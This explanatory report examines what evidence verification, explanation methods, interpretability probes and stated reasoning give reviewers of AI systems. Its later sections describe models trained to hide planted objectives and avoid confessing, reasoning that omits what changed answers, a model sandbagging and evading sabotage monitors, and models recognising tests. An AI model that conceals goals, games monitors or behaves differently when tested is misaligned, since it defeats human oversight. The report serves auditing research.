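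In another set of 12 competition problems, verifiers had to check networks meant to guarantee the safety of simple control systems. The property had to hold throughout the system's stated range, not just near some test cases. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights. The best verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

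Proofs can also be worthwhile for somewhat larger networks if experts can say how the output should behave. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the readings do, and others require it to move in the right direction when the readings shift. A maintenance engineer could review these properties without knowing how a network works.

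Even then, the proof doesn't cover the whole mission. Proving the first ACAS Xu property in the table rules out one wrong piece of advice, but it doesn't establish which turn is right or whether the aircraft will turn in time. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, engineers must also model how the aircraft move. In 2026 two verifiers settled all 80 problems about whether a network could keep a small drone stable, but the problems represented the drone with another neural network, trained to imitate a drone's motion. How well those proofs apply to a real drone depends on how accurately that second network imitates one, which somebody has to test.

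*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that few had validated their methods in the real world. The strongest case for using a verifier now is a small controller whose engineers can already say what it must never do, including a controller that serves as a backup for a larger model nobody can verify.

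## What explanations of individual predictions give a reviewer

No one can prove that the customs model finds contraband, because the model is too large and its images are too hard to describe mathematically. Officials who can't get a proof often ask instead for an explanation of why the model flagged one container and let another through. Many explanation methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. The features might be pixels or patches in an image, or entries in paperwork such as the declared weight.

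### Four audiences

People in different roles need different things from an explanation:

| Audience | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the model get these images wrong? | Technical detail about many errors |
| Reviewer | Does the model rely on anything that will let it down in service? | Evidence about the whole model, and a reason to believe the explanation |
| Customs officer | Should I act on this flag? | Something short that the officer can check against the image |
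| Importer | Why did you open my container, and can I object? | Plain language about this one case |

These needs can conflict. An honest importer may deserve to know why officers opened a container, but a smuggler could use the same explanation to avoid inspection next time. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at NIST, 2021) discusses this risk and notes that several explanations, put together, can expose how a system works.

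The reviewer has the hardest question to answer because they must judge how the model will treat future containers, while the officer and the importer care about one output that already exists.

### What official bodies ask for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA separates explanations for end users, such as pilots, from explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. For the second group, explanations should at least help connect inputs with outputs, detect remaining bias in the model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The last is a lot to expect, since a method would have to show that a behaviour is absent. EASA mentions saliency maps and several other methods but describes them as illustrative.

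EASA also wants systems to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Investigators may learn more from this data than from any attribution.

Explanations for end users should be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. If a system can lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. In an emergency, the crew may not need an explanation until afterwards. EASA suggests ways to meet each of these objectives except validity.

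Users who trust a system too much are the ones who most need a reason to check it. EASA says that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, which is probably true but seems a doubtful reason to give them less detail. EASA warned other regulators in September 2026 that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs.

EASA's concept paper treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and calls explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. EASA therefore does not offer explanations as a substitute for other evidence.

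Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

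A system can satisfy the first two principles with a clear explanation that is false. Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, because a model can flag the right container while the accompanying heat map highlights the wrong part of it. Phillips and colleagues wrote that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

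The US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles require relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the AI they work with. The department's shared testing programme, JATIC, develops software for evaluating models, and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes one contribution, a toolkit for making saliency maps. Testers who use the toolkit still have to decide what a saliency map must show for a model to pass.

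*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, calls for documentation that explains to lay readers such things as why the developers selected a particular data source. The customs agency could explain that choice from its records without knowing anything about the model's weights.

### Saliency maps and LIME

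A saliency map shows which pixels would change the output most if they changed slightly. To make a basic one, a program scores each pixel *xᵢ* by the size of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, where *f* is the output, and colours pixels with high scores brightly. The calculation is like the one used in training, but it takes derivatives with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

A pixel that appears dark in a saliency map can still affect the model's output. The two-neuron network in the discussion of proofs calculated *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.1). At *x* = 0.5 the output is 0.1, and small changes to *x* don't change it, so the saliency score is zero and a map would show *x* as dark. But the output would be 0 if *x* were 0, so this single input is responsible for the whole output.

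LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), makes larger changes. For an image, the program divides the picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula *g*, which adds up a score for each visible patch, by minimising

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

over the altered copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original. Patches with high scores in *g* are the explanation.

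LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an agency can use it on a supplier's model without seeing the weights. But the scores depend on how the program divides the image and how quickly π falls as the copies become less similar to the original. An X-ray with grey squares in it is also unlike anything the customs model learned from, so the model's response to such images may be weak evidence of how it responds to cargo.

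### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values were devised to divide a payment fairly among people who worked together. Lundberg and Lee applied them to machine-learning models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

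Suppose the agency has a second model that scores paperwork from 0 to 1. One container weighs 10% more than declared (feature A) and comes from a new shipper (feature B). To "remove" a feature, the program replaces it with the value from a reference container, which is at its declared weight and comes from an established shipper. The score is 0.9 with both features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.1 with neither.

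If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a change of 0.4. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 0.6. The average is 0.5. For B the changes are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. The two averages add up to 0.8, the difference between this container's score and the reference score.

For *n* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

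where the sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* keep their real values. With thirty features, there are about 537 million such sets for each feature, so programs usually estimate the answer.

Now suppose an analyst chooses a different reference container, one that is 4% overweight because that is typical of the containers officers open. The model and the container being explained stay the same:

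| | Reference weight as declared | Reference 4% overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score with A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with B only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of A (weight) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value of B (shipper) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Weight is the main reason for the flag when the container is compared with a perfectly declared one, and the new shipper is the main reason when it is compared with a typical suspicious one. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines. A report that gives Shapley values without the baseline is therefore incomplete. A developer who would rather not discuss new shippers could choose the perfectly declared container as the baseline.

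### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, preferably the smallest, that would have changed the decision. If the agency opens containers that score above 0.6, it could tell the importer that an established shipper with the same papers would have scored 0.5, or that a correctly declared weight would have lowered the score to 0.3. Both statements are true, and to choose the smaller change the agency must decide how large a change in declared weight is equivalent to a change of shipper.

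Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is easy to check. The reviewer changes the input as the counterfactual describes, runs the model and sees whether the decision changes. Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactuals need not reveal the system's internal workings, so a supplier can keep its design secret.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of their credit score (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might meet this requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

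Counterfactuals work less well for images. The smallest change that alters a network's answer is often spread across many pixels and too faint to see, so describing it to an importer would not help. The main limitation for reviewers is that each counterfactual covers only one changed input.

### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. To test saliency maps, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output end, and compared the maps before and after.

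Basic gradient maps and those from a method called Grad-CAM changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures, barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Some methods still produced sensible-looking maps for these networks.

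The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no learned model, produces images similar to some saliency maps. A saliency map that outlines a pistol in a cargo image may therefore show only that the pistol has clear edges.

Yona and Greenfeld objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the 2018 results partly reflect the chosen tasks. If the object is the only thing in the picture, even a good method may highlight it for both the trained and the damaged network. Using specially designed tasks, they found that some of the earlier conclusions may not hold. This is a good reason not to ban a method because of the 2018 results alone. It doesn't excuse a developer who has never run the test, which takes little effort and which a reviewer can request for the actual model. However, passing the test only shows that the map depends on the network's weights,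 and such a map can still be misleading.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they had often seen explanation methods contradict each other. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four data sets covering tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed.

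There are several ways to measure agreement between explanation methods. Suppose one method ranks the top three features of a container's paperwork as weight, shipper and route, and another ranks them as shipper, weight and cargo type. The methods share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 67%. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0%. The 67% feature agreement might satisfy an agency that only wants to know what to investigate, but the agency couldn't tell an importer what the main reason was, because the methods disagree about the top feature.

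When explanation methods disagreed, data scientists often chose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the methods measure different things, but it lets a developer with six explanations submit the most reassuring one. The remedy is to fix the method, its settings and the baseline before anyone sees the results, as NASA does with test plans.

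### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The best-known success for explanations resembles the bear detector. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 students, all of whom had studied machine learning, ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. They then showed the same students LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow:

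| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This was a small study without a control group, so some students may have changed their minds only because they had a second look. The effect on whether students noticed the snow is still large. It helped that snow is easy to recognise and that one of the model's mistakes was a husky standing in it.

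In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, asking whether explanations would alert somebody who didn't know what to look for. They added an artificial cue, such as a text tag, stripes or a slight blur, to one class of training images and checked that the resulting models relied on it. They then tested attributions, explanations based on human-named concepts, and explanations meant to identify influential training images.

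None of the three worked reliably when the cue was unknown, and blur was especially difficult. A heat map can highlight a tag in the corner, but blur affects the whole image, so there is no particular place to highlight. Attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that models relied on cues they did not use.

A lane number printed on each port image is like the tag, and an explanation might reveal that the customs model relies on it. But if the older scanner takes blurrier images and officers use it for suspicious lorries, the model could learn to flag blurry images, and a reviewer could look through hundreds of heat maps without noticing this.

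### Impossibility results

Better attribution methods might solve some of these problems, but there is a mathematical limit to what many such methods can show. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

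"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that, for model families as flexible as neural networks, methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The results cover questions such as whether a model uses a spurious feature and whether increasing a feature would increase the output.

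In an invented example, two models score containers from 0 to 1 by density alone, and both give 0.2 at the baseline density of 0. The first model's score rises steadily with density and is 0.8 at a density of 0.6. The second model's score rises to 0.9 at a density of 0.5, then falls to 0.8 at 0.6. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between a container's score and the baseline score, so at a density of 0.6, density gets an attribution of 0.6 in both models. But a slightly denser container would score higher in the first model and lower in the second.

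Running both models at a density of 0.61 gives 0.81 and 0.79, which answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this approach. Once the question is stated precisely, running the model repeatedly on chosen inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every model, and the students who spotted the snow did learn something. But an official who has only the attribution can't tell whether it is informative for the model under review. A developer can also build a model whose attributions hide its reliance on a feature it should not use.

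In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva accept earlier findings that even exactly calculated SHAP scores can misrank features for some models, and propose a new definition of the scores that avoids the known failures. It is too early to say whether other failures will be found. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research* (2025), McKenzie, Abel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories conclude that explainable AI is progressing but needs further development.

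### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice the model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged which of three conditions had caused it. Some saw predictions from a reasonably good model, and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant areas.

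| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Good model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Good model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. With heat maps, the drop was about 2 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Most clinicians apparently didn't conclude from a strange heat map that they should ignore the model.

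Showing people the model itself can even make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output. But participants who could see inside the model were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

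In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found no significant evidence that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI.

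Explanations that make an AI's answer quick to check can help people catch its mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to verify. Across five studies with 731 participants, the benefit depended on how much effort the explanation saved.

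This is encouraging for the part of the customs officer's job that involves checking flagged containers. A box drawn around a suspicious shape shows the officer where to look, and if it surrounds a bicycle pump, the officer can leave the container shut. But the agency's main requirement is about the containers the model misses. The boxes don't help with those, because officers have no flag to check and probably never look at the image.

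### Models that people can read

Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that officials should use models people can read, such as a short list of rules. An explanation that always agreed with a black-box model would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, nobody knows which ones. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model.

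Rudin's main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules learned from data does about as well. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can apply these rules by hand, and a judge can object that the first one penalises defendants for being young and male. COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, however, so matching it is not difficult.

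In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up separate curves for features such as age and blood pressure, plus some for pairs of features. Doctors can inspect each of these curves. The model's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is very hard to read.

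In one part of the model, asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because the hospitals had sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed urgent treatment. The mistake would have improved the model's score in a test on data from the same hospitals. Doctors found it because they could read the model.

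Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers believe making a model readable reduces its accuracy, and that Rudin disputes this, at least as a general rule. Whether accuracy suffers seems to depend on the data. In a table of medical or financial records, each column already means something, and the loss of accuracy is often small. A pixel means nothing on its own, so a readable formula over the pixels of a cargo image would be useless.

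Researchers have also tried to build readable image networks. One well-known design compares parts of a picture, such as a bird's beak, with stored examples, and its developers reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that differences in image compression could affect which parts the network treated as similar. People looking at the matched pictures would assume that the match was based on a visible feature, such as the beak.

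Readable models are not always easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature in two public policy problems. People sometimes understood black-box models with explanations as well as they understood supposedly readable ones, and extra information could confuse them.

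This result weakens the case for readable models as an aid to ordinary users more than the case for using them in reviews, because a reviewer has weeks and can consult a lung specialist. In the asthma example, it was enough for one knowledgeable person to look at one curve.

Rudin would let an agency use a black box only if it could show that no readable model is as accurate, but nobody can try every readable model. It is more practical to require the developer to build the best readable model it can and report both models' scores on the same secret test data. If the paperwork model catches 91% of false declarations and a list of ten rules catches 90%, the official should probably choose the list. For the X-ray images, the readable model might catch 60%, and the agency would then have to rely on the other kinds of evidence.

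### Following up an explanation

Suppose a reviewer examines heat maps for 50 containers that the customs model flagged, and in 20 of them the lane number in the corner is bright. The bright lane numbers could be a false alarm of the kind Adebayo and colleagues found. To check, the agency takes 400 images of containers that officers searched and found to be clean, of which the model flagged 4%. It changes the lane number in each image to that of the lane used for suspicious lorries and runs the model again. If the share flagged stays at 4%, the reviewer can drop the matter. If it rises to 30%, the model depends on the lane number, and the evidence is the 26-point rise rather than the heat maps.

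The reviewer should run the same check even if no heat map highlights the lane number, and repeat it for other cues officers can think of, such as image sharpness or the time of day. Fifty heat maps that all highlight contraband show nothing about the containers the model did not flag, and they could look the same if the model also relied on blur.

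## What a reviewer learns from a large model's internals and stated reasoning

Changing the lane number and rerunning the customs model gives a clear result because that model produces one answer about one image. Agencies now also buy general language models, which produce text. A benefits office might use one to read claimants' letters, choose which team should deal with each, and draft a reply. The model writes the reply in pieces about the size of a short word, and an attribution method scores every input word for each piece. A 300-word reply to a 2,000-word file would come with at least 600,000 scores. A reviewer who read them all still wouldn't know whether the model follows the office's rules.

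Researchers offer two other sources of evidence: the model's internal activity as it processes text, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

### Probes

For each piece of text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. They collect texts with and without some property, record the activations for each, and fit a weight for every number in the list. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe calculates

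score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and reports the property when the score exceeds a threshold. The language model itself stays the same.

Some probes detect deception very well. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which probes separated honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Suppose the office's model drafts 100,000 replies a month, and ten of them mislead claimants in a way that such a probe detects. The probe would flag nine or ten of those and about 1,000 honest replies. Reading the flagged replies would be tedious but much less work than reading all 100,000.

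Researchers designed the experiment's scenarios, and a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If all the deceptive examples concern money, the probe may detect talk of money, much as the bear detector relied on snow. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. Researchers can check whether it does with activation patching, which replaces some activations with ones recorded from a different text to see whether the output changes.

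The office probably couldn't do any of this itself, because suppliers of the most capable models rarely let customers see activations. It would depend on the supplier or on an outside evaluator with special access, and someone would have to recheck the probes whenever the supplier changed the model. O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that even specialist evaluators, including the US government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access they need.

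### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find a property only if somebody has thought of it and collected examples. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list what the activations represent without choosing the properties first. The individual numbers in *h* are hard to interpret because a model can represent more concepts than it has numbers, so each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites *h* as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Training adjusts the features *dᵢ* and their strengths *aᵢ* to make

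‖*h* − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*‖² + λ Σ |*aᵢ*|

as small as possible. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of *h*, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers, or another language model, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "coffee".

The label given to a feature is a guess. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2026 paper on this problem, *When the coffee feature activates on coffins*, and studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or than random baselines, on practical tasks. Reviewers can use a feature, like a heat map, only as a suggestion of what to investigate.

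### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an exercise to test whether auditors could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. Researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. The teams that could study the model's weights and activations did much better than a team denied access to data.

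Seth and Sankarapu treat this as support for analysing internals. But the teams had access to different data as well as different tools, and a comparison of four teams can't show which difference mattered more.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

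| Help for the agent, besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that prompts the target to write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations adjusted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with one model, which had a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and found the bias in 8 runs. With tools that only varied the prompts, it found the bias in 15. The honesty adjustment made the agent less effective because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have,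 and the agent wasted effort on those.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a real model with a hidden problem would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

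A reviewer can calculate how much an audit that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has such a behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 58% of hidden behaviours and reports nothing, the chance that this model has one falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the auditor detects only 22%, the chance falls to 8%. The real effect is less certain because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

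### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Reading a model's reasoning is much easier than analysing its activations. If the office's model writes that a letter contains a new address and therefore belongs with the records team, any caseworker can follow that. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it includes what influenced the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. When training led a model to exploit hints more, its reasoning mentioned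 them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the training method and the developer than on the model's size. The models acknowledged a user's opinion given as a hint only 53.9% of the time, which should worry an agency whose staff add their own comments to a file. Young also found that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two models may come from the scoring.

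A reviewer's findings also depend on how much of the model's output the supplier shows the agency. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, reports that words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Using such a word is weaker evidence than admitting that the hint changed the answer, but an agency that buys only the final answers loses most of this information.

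The office can run the same kind of test on its own cases. Suppose it takes 500 old claims and adds a note to each saying that a neighbour suspects fraud. The model's recommendation changes in 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the neighbour in 12 of those 40. The office can tell from the changed recommendations alone that the model gives weight to gossip, but a caseworker who relied on the reasoning would notice the problem in fewer than a third of those 40 claims.

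Reasoning can be unfaithful in this sense and still be worth monitoring. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that the reasoning only has to correlate with the behaviour a monitor looks for. This standard is reasonable for catching some misconduct, but too weak for a review that relies on the reasoning to show that misconduct is absent.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning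 hidden in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, a technical report on the model, as saying that monitorability also decreased in its standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing the decrease as "substantial".

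OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour still occurs but no longer appears in that text.

Models may continue to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more calculation without written words. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. An agency whose approval depends on readable reasoning should therefore require it in the contract.

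### Models that can tell they are being tested

Suppose the office tests its model on 3,000 invented letters and gets no harmful replies. Under the zero-failure rule, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 replies to letters like these would be harmful. The claim doesn't extend to real letters if the model can tell the two kinds apart and responds to them differently. Testing another 3,000 invented letters wouldn't help, because the model could recognise those too.

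Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. The models told the two apart with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

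Studies differ on how much a model's statements about being tested affect its behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they edited models' reasoning. Adding or removing such statements changed how often the models took covert actions, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes. The same paper cites a study in which the size and direction of such effects varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which such statements had little effect on what models did. A reviewer therefore can't apply a standard correction to a test score or assume that the model behaves better in tests.

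Searching a model's stated reasoning for remarks that it is being tested isn't a reliable way to check whether it has recognized a test. O'Brien describes tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Activations may reveal more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7.

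Some evaluators have begun to withhold conclusions when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment for this reason. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

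The benefits office can build a realistic test more easily than most laboratories because it has thousands of real letters. If it removes the names and sends old letters through the same software that the model will use in service, the test will contain few clues that it is a test. The office could also measure how recognisable the test is, using the tools that Li and colleagues published, and report the result beside the score.

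### The dispute over behavioural evidence

Seth and Sankarapu, whose position paper appeared in May 2026, argue that rules on AI increasingly demand evidence that tests of behaviour cannot supply. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and concluded that many presume proof of such things as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that has none. In terms of probability,

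odds after the test = odds before × *P*(record | hidden objective) / *P*(record | no hidden objective)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the test changes nothing, however long it runs.

The argument holds for a model that hides its objective perfectly, but many models would not. In *AuditBench*, an agent with only chat access found the planted behaviour in about a third of its runs, so a search that finds nothing slightly lowers the odds that a model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the rules is also open to question. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts. California's SB-53, one of their main examples, requires developers to produce a transparency report on catastrophic risk, and they infer the claim about hidden objectives from that requirement. They acknowledge that many such rules may be meant to require a documented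 process instead of proof.

They want lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards for claims that something is absent. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe with an AUC of at least 0.95 on examples it has not seen
- an activation-patching result that identifies which parts of the model produce the behaviour
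- a comparison showing that those parts developed during safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce each result on secure hardware, with thresholds and computing time fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the result failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two kinds are feasible now, at least on a small scale, for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for the largest models.

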